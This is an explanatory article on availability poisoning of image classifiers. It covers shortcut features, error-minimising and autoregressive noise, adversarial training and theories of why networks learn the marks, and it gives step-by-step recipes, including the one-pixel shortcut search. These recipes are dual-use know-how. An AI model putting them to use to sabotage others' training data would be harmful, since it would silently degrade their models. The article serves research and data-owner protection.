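# Shortcut features and data poisoning of image classifiers that survive adversarial training

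## What is data poisoning with shortcut features?

Data poisoning means altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns from it. One form targets image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. The poisoner adds a small mark to every training picture and makes the mark depend on the category, so all the cats might get one faint texture and all the trucks another. A neural network trained on these pictures tends to learn the marks instead of the animals and vehicles, because the marks are easier to learn. It then classifies marked pictures almost perfectly, but does little better than guessing on ordinary ones. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) produced this effect by changing a single pixel in each image.

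### How an image classifier learns

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so a network receives an image as 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually divide these by 255 to bring them between 0 and 1, so they give the sizes of changes as fractions such as 8/255.

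Experiments usually use ResNet-18, a network with 18 layers of adjustable weights. For each image it outputs ten probabilities, one per class. A loss function scores this output, most commonly with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. For each batch of images, the training program computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the gradient), then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Wu and colleagues train for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set.

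The weights then stay fixed while the network classifies the test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images is called clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, random guessing would score 10%, and a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary data reaches about 94%.

The loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the right class, so the network can learn any pattern in the 3,072 numbers that raises this probability, even one that has nothing to do with what a bird is.

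### Shortcut features

If most of the cows in a training set stand on grass, a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases. One is a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did much worse on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate. The grass and the token are both shortcut features, which are signals that predict the label in the training images but are absent from, or useless on, the images the model is later given.

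Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons in a toy dataset. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its image, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, and its performance fell to chance when they broke the link between shape and position. Rules based on shape and position fit the training images equally well, so the images provided no basis for choosing between them.

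Ordinary testing tends to miss this because the training and test images usually come from a random split of one collection, so the test cows stand on grass too. Exposing the shortcut requires images from a different distribution. A poisoner creates that difference on purpose. As Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, the poison shifts the distribution of the training images, so normal test images become the unfamiliar ones. A trainer who holds back part of a poisoned collection for testing may therefore see nothing wrong, since the held-back images carry the same marks.

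### Availability poisoning and its neighbours

Availability poisoning means altering training images, with their labels left correct, so that a model trained on them does badly on all unaltered images. A poisoned image of a frog still looks like a frog to a person, and its label is still "frog". The method is named for its aim of making the data unavailable for learning. The altered images are also commonly called unlearnable examples, after *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021).

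Backdoor attacks also alter training images, but the poisoner must later alter test images too. The poisoner uses the training images to tie a trigger, such as a small sticker, to a chosen class, then adds the same trigger to a test image to make the model predict that class. The model works normally on images without the trigger. An availability poison has roughly the opposite effect, since the model fails when the mark is missing. The two kinds of attack overlap somewhat. Huang and colleagues tested their own marks as backdoor triggers, and the marks worked more than about 75% of the time only when at least 80% of the training images had carried them.

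Other attackers want the trained model to misclassify one or a few chosen test images and behave normally otherwise. This makes the damage hard to notice, but it doesn't help someone who wants to make the whole dataset worthless.

Adversarial examples are test images with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes an already trained model give a wrong answer. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies them as evasion attacks because they involve no tampering with the training data. But the same images can also be used for poisoning. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) put adversarial examples into a training set under their original labels and found that the set could no longer be used to train a classifier for natural images.

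### Saboteurs and data owners

One kind of person who might poison data is a saboteur who wants to break someone else's model. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) considered security systems that gather their own training data, such as decoy computers that collect samples of malicious software. An attacker usually cannot access the existing database but can submit new samples.

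A data owner wants to make their pictures useless to strangers. Yu and colleagues cite a company that collected more than three billion face images for commercial recognition systems without asking anyone. Huang and colleagues describe a user who alters their photographs before posting them. A company scrapes the altered copies and trains a system on them, and the system then fails to recognise the user in a new, unaltered photograph. When Huang and colleagues tested this with 50 of 10,575 people, the system recognised unaltered pictures of those 50 only 16% of the time, against 86% for everyone else. Later work also addresses artists' and photographers' copyright, and *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects this motive to lawsuits such as Getty Images' case against Stability AI.

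The owner's motive now dominates the literature, though *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) still lists both defence and attack among the purposes of the methods. Part of the reason is probably that a saboteur can seldom alter an entire training set, whereas owners can always alter their own pictures. Availability poisons need to cover all the images, or at least all the images of a class, because a network can learn well from whatever clean ones remain.

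The change of motive has made the terminology inconsistent. The person who alters the data is the attacker for Biggio and colleagues but the defender for Huang and colleagues, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call whoever trains the model the adversary. The neutral terms are "poisoner" for whoever alters the images and "trainer" for whoever trains a model on them.

Whatever the motive, the poisoner has less control than the trainer. The poisoner can alter the images only before release, cannot interfere with the training, and does not know which network the trainer will use. The trainer chooses the architecture, starting weights and training procedure, and may crop, recolour or otherwise process the images first.

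### What the poisoner tries to solve

Yu and colleagues write the goal as a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f^*(x),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad f^*\in\arg\min_f\sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label, $\delta_i$ the change the poisoner makes to it, $\ell$ the loss and $\Delta$ the set of changes small enough to be acceptable. In the right-hand part, the trainer finds the model $f^*$ with the lowest loss on the altered images. In the left-hand part, the poisoner picks the changes so that $f^*$ has the highest possible loss on clean images drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$.

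Nobody can solve this problem exactly for deep networks. Judging a single candidate set of changes would take a full training run, and there are 50,000 images to change. The formula also assumes one kind of model, whereas the trainer may use any. Under the definition in *SoK*, data are unlearnable if, with high probability, accuracy on clean images stays below some low ceiling whatever learning algorithm the trainer picks. Researchers can check this only for the networks and training procedures they have tried.

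### Measuring the change

The limit on the changes is called the perturbation budget, and it is measured with one of three norms. The norms are easiest to understand when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Noise that moves some values by 3/255 and others by 8/255 has a size of 8/255.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squares. Moving one value by 0.3 and another by 0.4 gives 0.5.
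- The L0 norm counts the pixels that change. Painting one black pixel white gives 1, and so does making it very slightly grey.

The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. Noise that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 size of about 1.74. Turning one mid-grey pixel white moves three values by 0.5, for an L2 size of about 0.87, half that of the noise. But its L-infinity size is 0.5, about 16 times that of the noise.

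A class-wise poison alters every image of a class in the same way, so CIFAR-10 needs only ten patterns, while a sample-wise poison alters each image differently and needs 50,000. Class-wise patterns take less work to make and have an obvious link to the label, but they are also easier to expose. Yu and colleagues note that one leak can be enough for the trainer to work out the pattern and remove it from all the related images. The one-pixel shortcut is class-wise because it gives all the images of a class the same colour at the same position, although the amount by which the pixel changes depends on its original colour.

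### How to make error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues replaced the two-level problem with an easier one. They looked for noise that makes the training loss as *small* as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

A network learns from its errors. If the noise already brings the loss on an image close to zero, the gradient is also close to zero, and the network learns almost nothing more from that image.

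The poisoner computes the noise using a surrogate model, a network trained as a stand-in for the trainer's. Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with weights $\theta$. On CIFAR-10, they trained it for ten steps on images with the current noise, then froze its weights and updated the noise. For each image, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, moved every value by a tenth of the budget in the direction that lowers the loss, and clipped the noise to the budget of 8/255. They made 20 such moves per round for sample-wise noise and one for class-wise noise. They repeated these rounds until the surrogate's error on the noisy images dropped below 1% for sample-wise noise, or 10% for class-wise noise. The surrogate has to train only briefly in each round, because with longer training it would reach a low loss by learning the pictures themselves, leaving little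 loss for the noise to reduce.

Generating the noise takes about 60% of the time of a normal training run for sample-wise noise and 10% for class-wise noise. Surprisingly, noise that raises the loss instead of lowering it can also work. Fowl and colleagues made adversarial examples this way, using a surrogate that had already finished training. Their result conflicts with that of Huang and colleagues, who had reported a few months earlier that sample-wise noise of this kind did not stop a network from learning.

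### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way of training a network on the worst-case version of each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

This differs from the formula for error-minimising noise only in the inner "max". For every image, the trainer looks for the change within the budget that raises the current network's loss the most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. If the loss stays low even with the worst change, no permitted change can make the network misclassify that image.

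Finding the true maximum is too hard, so the trainer approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs the loss:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x\ell\big(f_\theta(x^t),y\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 (the usual 8/255) and seven steps of size 2. A pixel value of 100 starts at a random point between 92 and 108, moves by 2 at each step and stays within that range. Wu and colleagues used ten steps of the same size.

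The search has to start again each time an image comes up, because the weights have changed and the old worst case may no longer be the worst. Using several steps also helps. When Mądry and colleagues used a single large step, their networks adapted to the narrow set of images it produced and stayed vulnerable to PGD. Seven steps require seven extra gradient computations for every weight update, so training takes several times as long. NIST notes that the resulting models usually lose some accuracy on clean images.

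Mądry and colleagues designed adversarial training to defend against changes to test images, and they assumed that the training images were clean. A trainer with poisoned data has only the poisoned version of each image, so the search for adversarial changes has to be centred on that version.

### From one bad point to one pixel

Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. They added one crafted image to a training set of 100 handwritten digits, and in the runs they showed, the error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. Deep networks were harder to disrupt this way. Error-minimising noise, introduced in January 2021, was an early method that reduced their accuracy nearly to chance using changes people could not see. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (Evtimov, Covert and colleagues, June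 2021) used hand-designed patterns instead of optimised noise. These were bright dots scattered in a fixed pattern for each class, handwritten class numbers as watermarks, and patches of lighter and darker shading. The sparsest dots altered, on average, 22 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and still seriously reduced accuracy.

In May 2022, Wu and colleagues reduced the shortcut to a single pixel per image, and they presented the work at ICLR in 2023. A quick search chooses the pixel's position and colour for each class, without a surrogate model. The one-pixel shortcut remains a laboratory result. In their 2026 survey of protective methods, Zhang, Chen and colleagues list it with no evidence of deployment.

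## Why does a network learn the shortcut and not the object?

A poisoned photograph of a frog contains both a frog and a mark. A network could lower its training loss by learning either, but it usually learns the mark. Researchers agree on this but not on the reason, and each proposed explanation fits some poisons better than others.

### Moving the marks to other images

Low accuracy on clean images doesn't prove that a network has learned the marks. The poison might have damaged the pictures until there was little left to learn, or the network might have memorised each training picture as a whole. In 2022 Wu and colleagues tested what the network had learned with a shuffling experiment. They trained one ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, one on images with error-minimising noise and one on images with the one-pixel shortcut. They then took each perturbation off its own image, added it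 to another training image and kept the label that belonged to the perturbation:

$$(x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i)\ \longrightarrow\ (x_j+\delta_i,\ y_i)$$

A picture of a truck might now carry a frog's perturbation and the label "frog". A network that classifies only by the perturbation scores 100%, while one that classifies by the object in the picture scores about 10%, because one picture in ten happens to come from the class on its label.

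Accuracy on five versions of the training images, in per cent:

| Images shown | Trained on clean images | Trained on error-minimising noise | Trained on one-pixel shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.96 | 25.16 | 15.48 |
| Error-minimising noise | 94.00 | 99.99 | 15.54 |
| Error-minimising noise, shuffled | 9.97 | 48.97 | 10.15 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 99.52 | 25.07 | 99.97 |
| One-pixel shortcut, shuffled | 9.82 | 10.35 | 72.43 |

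When the perturbations were moved to new pictures, the network trained on one-pixel data predicted the class associated with the perturbation 72.43% of the time, compared with 48.97% for the network trained on error-minimising noise. The network trained on clean images scored about 10% on both shuffled sets, as expected if it classifies by the picture. It also recognised 99.52% of the unshuffled one-pixel images, so the pixel had not damaged them. The one-pixel network's accuracy on its own training pictures fell from 99.97% to 15.48% when the pixel was removed, so it had not memorised the pictures.

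The 72.43% figure probably understates how much the network relies on the pixel. Wu and colleagues define the perturbation as the target colour minus the original colour, so adding it to a different image may not produce the target colour the network learned. For example, if the target value is 1 and the original was 0.7, the perturbation is 0.3. Adding that to an image where the value is 0.2 gives 0.5 instead of 1.

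A low score on shuffled images is harder to interpret. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) repeated the test on newer poisons, including a version of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training. A network trained on that noise followed the moved perturbations only 17.71% of the time, but its accuracy on clean test images was just 23%, so it had not learned the objects either. Perhaps it had learned combinations of noise and image that shuffling breaks up.

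Poisoned networks sometimes learn the object too. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, recovered useful features from several such networks by retraining only the last layer. The puzzle is why a network's answers depend so heavily on the mark when it could also learn from the picture.

### Marks that a linear model can classify

Noise that lowers the training loss and noise that raises it can both ruin a model, so Yu and colleagues (2022) looked for what these poisons have in common. They trained a linear model on the perturbations alone, giving each one the label of its image. For CIFAR-10 this model has 30,720 weights, one per pixel value per class. For each class, it multiplies every pixel value by its weight and adds up the products, then it picks the class with the largest sum. Data are linearly separable if such a model can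 classify all of them correctly.

The linear model reached 100% training accuracy on the error-minimising noise and on the perturbations from three other methods. It reached 91.5% on those from a fifth method, the untargeted adversarial examples of Fowl and colleagues, but only 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Training accuracy measures how easily the model can fit the data, not how well it handles new examples.

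Yu and colleagues also checked whether the result was an artefact of the surrogate models. Most networks use the ReLU activation function, which makes them piecewise linear, so they might produce linear-looking noise. When Yu and colleagues replaced ReLU with the smooth tanh function in the surrogates for error-minimising noise and adversarial examples, a linear model still fitted at least 92.7% of the perturbations.

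The one-pixel shortcut fits the pattern. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear model on complete poisoned images, and it fitted 100% of the one-pixel images, compared with 54% of clean ones.

A short calculation shows why such a signal gets ahead. Take a linear classifier whose weights all start at zero, so that it gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. If the classes are equally common and the loss is cross-entropy, the first step of gradient descent over the full training set changes the weight between pixel value $j$ and class $k$ by

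$$\Delta w_{kj}=0.1\,\eta\,\big(\bar{x}^{(k)}_j-\bar{x}_j\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\bar{x}^{(k)}_j$ is the average of that value over images of class $k$, and $\bar{x}_j$ is its average over all images. If a value averages 0.5 in every class and the poisoner sets it to 1 in every frog image, its overall average rises to 0.55, so the difference for frogs is 0.45. In ordinary photographs the class averages are much closer together, because frogs appear in different places, sizes and colours. The weight on the poisoned value therefore grows much faster than most other weights.

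Once the shortcut has grown, features the network learns more slowly, such as the shape of a frog, receive almost no gradient, just as with error-minimising noise. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability given to that class, so its size falls from 0.9 when $p$ is 0.1 to 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Deep networks don't follow this calculation exactly, but Wu and colleagues saw the behaviour it predicts: every network they trained on one-pixel data reached very high training accuracy within several epochs, much sooner than on clean data.

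Researchers call the general preference for simple features simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues studied it in 2020 with images that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, one above the other. Yu and colleagues point out that a shortcut like the digit is plainly visible and would spoil the data for normal use. Their experiments extend the idea to signals that lie on top of the object and are too faint for people to notice. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues treat simplicity bias as the basis of a family of poisons that can be constructed without gradients, including the one-pixel shortcut.

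### Synthetic noise

Existing poisons are linearly separable, but that doesn't show that separability makes them work. Yu and colleagues therefore built separable noise without using a surrogate model or the images. The procedure for 32-by-32 images is as follows.

1. Give each class a different corner of a cube in 25 dimensions.
2. For each training image, draw a random point near the corner of its class. The points of a class vary, and their spread has a different shape for each class, but a flat boundary can separate any two classes if the cube is large enough.
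3. Arrange the point's 25 coordinates in a 5-by-5 grid and enlarge each one into an 8-by-8 patch of constant value. Crop the result from 40 by 40 pixels to 32 by 32.
4. Scale the pattern down to an L2 size of about 1.30 and add it to the image.

Generating the synthetic noise for all of CIFAR-10 took under three seconds without a graphics processor, while error-minimising noise took about an hour. A ResNet-18 trained on images with the synthetic noise scored 13.54% on clean test images, compared with 94.69% after clean training and 19.93% with error-minimising noise. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the synthetic noise cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.7% to 11.0%.

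The patches were essential. When Yu and colleagues instead drew a separate number for every pixel value, test accuracy stayed high. The likely reason is the trainer's random crops and flips. A crop can shift the picture by a few pixels, which puts an unrelated number at every position if each pixel has its own. With 8-by-8 patches, a two-pixel sideways shift leaves three quarters of each patch in place. Yu and colleagues suggest that patches help because they make neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in natural images.

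They describe linear separability as sufficient for a successful poison, but the noise without patches was also separable, and it failed. The signal must also survive the processing that the trainer applies to the images. The one-pixel shortcut survives ordinary crops and flips without patches, probably because its extreme colour still stands out from its neighbours when the pixel moves a little. The search for the pixel favours colours far from the originals.

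### A shorter route from the starting weights

Wu and colleagues attribute a network's preference for the shortcut to the path that training takes. A large network can fit its training set with many settings of its weights, and gradient descent tends to stop at one near its starting point. If a setting that uses the shortcut is closer to that starting point than one that uses the object, training should reach the shortcut first.

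They measured the distance as $\|\theta-\theta_0\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights since the start. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the network trained on one-pixel data had moved much less than the one trained on clean data. The network trained on error-minimising noise also ended up closer to the start. They then plotted the loss around the trained weights and found that it was much flatter for the one-pixel network. They take this to mean that its solution would be harder to leave during training.

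Ordinary training on the poisoned set doesn't reach a better solution, even though one exists. The network trained on clean images classified 99.52% of the one-pixel images correctly, so its weights would work almost as well on the poisoned training set.

The distance measurement shows that fitting the pixel takes a smaller change in the weights than fitting the pictures. It is less certain that this smaller change causes the network to prefer the pixel, because a network that reaches 90% in fewer steps will usually have moved less, whatever made it fast. The flatness is weaker evidence, since a plot can show only a few of the millions of directions the weights can move in. Researchers also more often associate flat minima with good performance on new images, which is the opposite of what happens here.

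Another result fits the distance account poorly. Wu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 that had already learned clean CIFAR-10 and continued its training on the one-pixel images, and it ended up in the same kind of poor solution. But the weights it started from already classified nearly all the poisoned images correctly, so the nearest good solution was its starting point. Weight decay may have moved it away, because this standard setting keeps shrinking all the weights and so favours solutions that work with small ones. Large steps at the start of the new training may also have done so. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

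Wu and colleagues found the preference for the shortcut both in convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and in vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them. After the first layer of a convolutional network, ResNet-18, the version trained with the one-pixel shortcut already responded less to the picture than the version trained on clean images.

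### Noise that a linear model cannot classify

Autoregressive noise is a counterexample to the claim that effective perturbations have to be linearly separable. The noise starts from random values, and each later value is a weighted sum of the other eight values in a 3-by-3 window, all generated before it. Each class has its own eight weights. A filter with those eight weights and −1 in the ninth place outputs exactly zero everywhere on noise of its own class.

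*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) shows how easy this makes the task for a convolutional network. It describes a three-layer network with ten such filters, one per class, in which every weight is set by hand rather than trained. The network outputs the class whose filter gives zero. It correctly classified all 5,000 noise patterns from each class.

A linear model cannot do this, because the class determines only how neighbouring values relate, not the value at any particular position. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear model fitted 39.58% of the autoregressive perturbations and 53.88% of clean images, so by this measure the noise is harder to classify than the photographs. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on images with the noise scored only 13.77% on clean test images. In the 2026 shuffling test by Liu and colleagues, a network trained on autoregressive noise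 still predicted the noise's class 99.52% of the time when the noise was moved to other pictures, so it had learned the noise.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that "simple" may describe effective perturbations better than "linearly separable". Which perturbations count as simple then depends on the network. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained several architectures on the same poisoned sets, and the results for autoregressive noise differed sharply between architectures. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent.

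| Network | Clean training images | Error-minimising noise | Autoregressive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, fully connected | 56.15 | 32.50 | 56.75 |
| Three layers, fully connected | 62.12 | 28.54 | 62.02 |
| LeNet-5 (small convolutional) | 80.68 | 26.30 | 73.33 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45 | 24.17 | 17.41 |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 90.92 | 27.35 | 24.16 |

Autoregressive noise severely harms ResNet-18 but has no effect on the fully connected networks, which have a separate weight for each position and no small filters. It also harms the vision transformer, perhaps because the transformer applies the same weights to every small patch of the image and can therefore pick up relations between neighbouring pixels. Error-minimising noise harms all five networks. Some poisons are therefore easy shortcuts only for certain networks.

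### Why linear classifiers suffer less

Zhu and colleagues raise a different objection to the linear account. If poisons work by adding a linear shortcut, they should harm linear classifiers most. Zhu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on four kinds of poisoned CIFAR-10 data and measured 32% to 37% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 39.13% after clean training. Error-minimising noise lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by 7 points and ResNet-18's by 70.

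The linear classifier lost less accuracy than ResNet-18 partly because it started with less. Random guessing gives 10%, and the linear classifier began about 29 points above that, compared with 84 for ResNet-18. Even so, the linear classifier kept about three quarters of its accuracy above chance, while ResNet-18 kept only a sixth.

The way a linear model adds up its inputs may explain some of this. Its score for a poisoned image is

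$$w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\delta$$

On a clean image the second term disappears, but the first remains, along with whatever the weights have learned from the pictures. A deep network may not preserve that information, since its later layers can respond to the noise and discard the rest. If this is right, the objection is compatible with the finding that most noise is an easy linear signal, but such a signal causes far more damage in some models than in others, and a full explanation has to include depth.

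Zhu and colleagues found that, among networks trained on poisoned data, deeper ones were generally less accurate on clean images. With their own poison, for example, a linear classifier reached 36.60% accuracy, a two-layer network 17.82% and a three-layer network 11.43%. The damage was nearly complete in all the ResNets, which had 18 to 152 layers, so accuracy had little room to fall further with depth.

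### Mutual information

Zhu and colleagues propose that effective poisons weaken the statistical link between a network's features for clean images and its features for the poisoned versions. The features are the numbers that reach the last layer. Call them $Z$ for a clean image and $Z'$ for its poisoned version. The strength of the link is their mutual information:

$$I(Z,Z')=\int p(z,z')\,\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\,dz\,dz'$$

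This measure is zero if the clean and poisoned features are independent, and it grows as more can be inferred about one from the other. A network that responds mainly to the mark produces quite different features with and without it, so the clean features should give little information about the poisoned ones.

Their theorem connects this quantity to error on clean images:

$$R_{\text{clean}}\le R_{\text{poisoned}}-4I(Z,Z')+4H(Y)+\tfrac12 d(Z,Z')$$

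$R$ is the model's expected error, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty in the labels and $d$ measures the distance between the two feature distributions. The upper bound on the error on clean images rises as mutual information falls. The proof assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and that poisoning shifts them by a Gaussian amount.

The theorem cannot show that low mutual information makes a poison work, because a higher upper bound on error doesn't necessarily mean more error. The bound may also be too high to matter. With ten equally common classes, $4H(Y)$ is about 9.2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the inequality doesn't constrain it unless the mutual information is above about 2.

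The evidence is therefore mostly empirical. Mutual information is hard to estimate when there are hundreds of features, so Zhu and colleagues projected the features onto 2,000 random directions, estimated the mutual information along each and averaged the results. The average was 0.712 for a network trained on clean data, 0.675 for random noise, 0.640 for error-minimising noise and 0.562 for autoregressive noise. Across ten conditions, the drop in mutual information and the drop in accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean identical order. The linear separability of the perturbations had a correlation of only 0.03 with their effect.

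Both numbers need some caution. The ten conditions include harmless random noise at one end and, at the other, the group's own poison, which they designed to reduce mutual information. The correlation recalculated for the eight earlier poisons alone is 0.57, which could easily be chance with so few cases. The 0.03 is weaker evidence against the linear account than it looks, because most of the perturbations are between 97% and 100% separable and their order within that range means little.

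An experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives better support than a correlation because they deliberately lowered mutual information. They did this by adding a term to the procedure for making error-minimising noise. Estimated mutual information fell from 0.640 to 0.534, and ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. However, the extra term may also have changed the noise in other ways.

Their figures for adversarial training are harder to reconcile with the theory. Error-minimising noise lowered mutual information by 0.073, about the same as in ordinary training, but accuracy fell by half a point instead of 70 points. The comparison isn't exact, because random noise also lowered mutual information more under adversarial training (0.052 against 0.038 in ordinary training). Still, similar falls in mutual information can evidently accompany very different losses in accuracy.

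To turn the theory into a poison, Zhu and colleagues needed a quantity that was easier to optimise than mutual information. They proved that if the poisoned features of each class are close to Gaussian, mutual information has an upper limit that falls as those features cluster more tightly. They treat the uncertainty about the poisoned features once the clean ones are known as a constant. This is a strong assumption, because dividing all the poisoned features by ten would make them cluster much more tightly without changing the mutual information.

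The resulting method uses a surrogate network to adjust the noise so that images of the same class have similar features and images of different classes have dissimilar ones. Whether or not the theory is right, the poison reduced ResNet-18 to 9.95% accuracy, which is chance level, and it keeps part of its effect under adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues did not test the one-pixel shortcut, so there is no direct evidence on whether their account extends to it.

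### Poisons made with a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues added new support for a linear explanation the same year. They made an effective poison using only a linear classifier as the surrogate, a method they call perturbation-induced linearization.

They first train the linear classifier $f$ on clean images and freeze it. For each image $x$ with label $y$, they then look for a perturbation $\delta$ within the usual budget of 8/255 that minimises

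$$\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\delta),\,y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

The first term is small when the classifier can tell the class from the perturbation alone. The second is small when the classifier gives every class the same probability for the released image, $x-\delta$, which has the perturbation subtracted. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.9, so the first term dominates. In the released image, the picture content gives a linear model little information about the class, while the subtracted pattern is strongly associated with the label.

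Poisoning CIFAR-10 this way took about 40 seconds, compared with 27 minutes for error-minimising noise and 15 hours for the version designed to withstand adversarial training. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from 92.11% to 12.77%, and four other architectures fell to between 14% and 20%. Since the surrogate had no hidden layers, the poison cannot depend on any feature specific to deep networks.

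Liu and colleagues go further and suggest that poisons work by making the trained network behave more like a linear model. They test this indirectly by attacking test images with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step relative of PGD. The attack relies on a linear approximation of the network, so it should do more harm the more linear the network is. When half the training images were poisoned, a step of just 1/255 reduced accuracy by 10 to 25 points more than it did for comparable networks trained on clean images. The accuracy drop was larger for all eight poisons they compared, and the difference was among the largest for autoregressive noise.

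The measure is only a proxy, and the result has another possible explanation. A network that has learned to rely on patterns no stronger than 8/255 will be sensitive to small changes in pixel values whether or not it has become more linear.

Linearity alone also can't explain how far accuracy fell. The linear classifier that Zhu and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 39%, so a ResNet-18 that had merely become linear could still score three times the 12.77% that Liu and colleagues measured. The network must also have learned the wrong signal. Liu and colleagues' shuffling test supports this, because when they moved perturbations onto other training pictures, the network predicted the label that went with the perturbation 96.60% of the time.

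## How is the most effective single pixel found?

Wu and colleagues choose the pixel with simple arithmetic on the training images. For each class, their program scores every pairing of a pixel position with one of eight colours. The score is high when the new colour is far from the images' original colours at that position and the distance is about the same in every image. They write in the abstract of their ICLR paper that the new value should "mostly and stably deviate" from the originals. The program then applies the highest-scoring pairing to every image of the class.

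### The search step by step

The eight candidate colours are those whose red, green and blue values are each 0 or 1: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. For one class, such as the frogs, the search works as follows.

1. Pick a position and one of the eight colours.
2. In every frog image, measure how far the existing colour at that position is from the candidate colour.
3. Compute the mean and the variance of these distances, and divide the mean by the variance to get the score.
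4. Repeat this for all positions and colours, and keep the combination with the highest score.
5. Write the winning colour at the winning position in every frog image, and leave all other pixels alone.

The program then moves on to the next class. In symbols, the distance and the score are

$$d(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big|x_j(p)-\xi_j\big|,\qquad \mathcal{G}_k(p,\xi)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_k}\,[d(x)]}{\mathrm{Var}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_k}\,[d(x)]}$$

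Here $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the set of training images in class $k$, $p$ is the position, $x_j(p)$ is the value of colour channel $j$ at that position in image $x$, and $\xi_j$ is the candidate colour's value in the same channel. If the existing colour is (0.4, 0.3, 0.8) and the candidate is pure blue, (0, 0, 1), the distance is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. The largest possible distance is 3, for example from black to white.

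Wu and colleagues' notation looks more complicated because it represents the position as a grid of zeros with a single 1. Multiplying an image by this grid leaves only the chosen pixel, so the result is the same.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 positions, which gives 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 candidates per class. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for larger photographs, there are 401,408.

### A worked example

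Suppose a class has only three images. The table compares three candidates.

| Candidate | Distances in the three images | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0067 | 135 |
| B | 1.5, 0.3, 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.74 | 1.9 |
| C | 1.8, 1.6, 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.027 | 67.5 |

Candidate B changes the images more than A on average, but it scores far lower because it hardly changes the second image. Candidate C changes every image exactly twice as much as A but gets only half the score, because doubling all the distances doubles the mean and quadruples the variance. The formula therefore gives more weight to how consistent the changes are across images than to how large they are.

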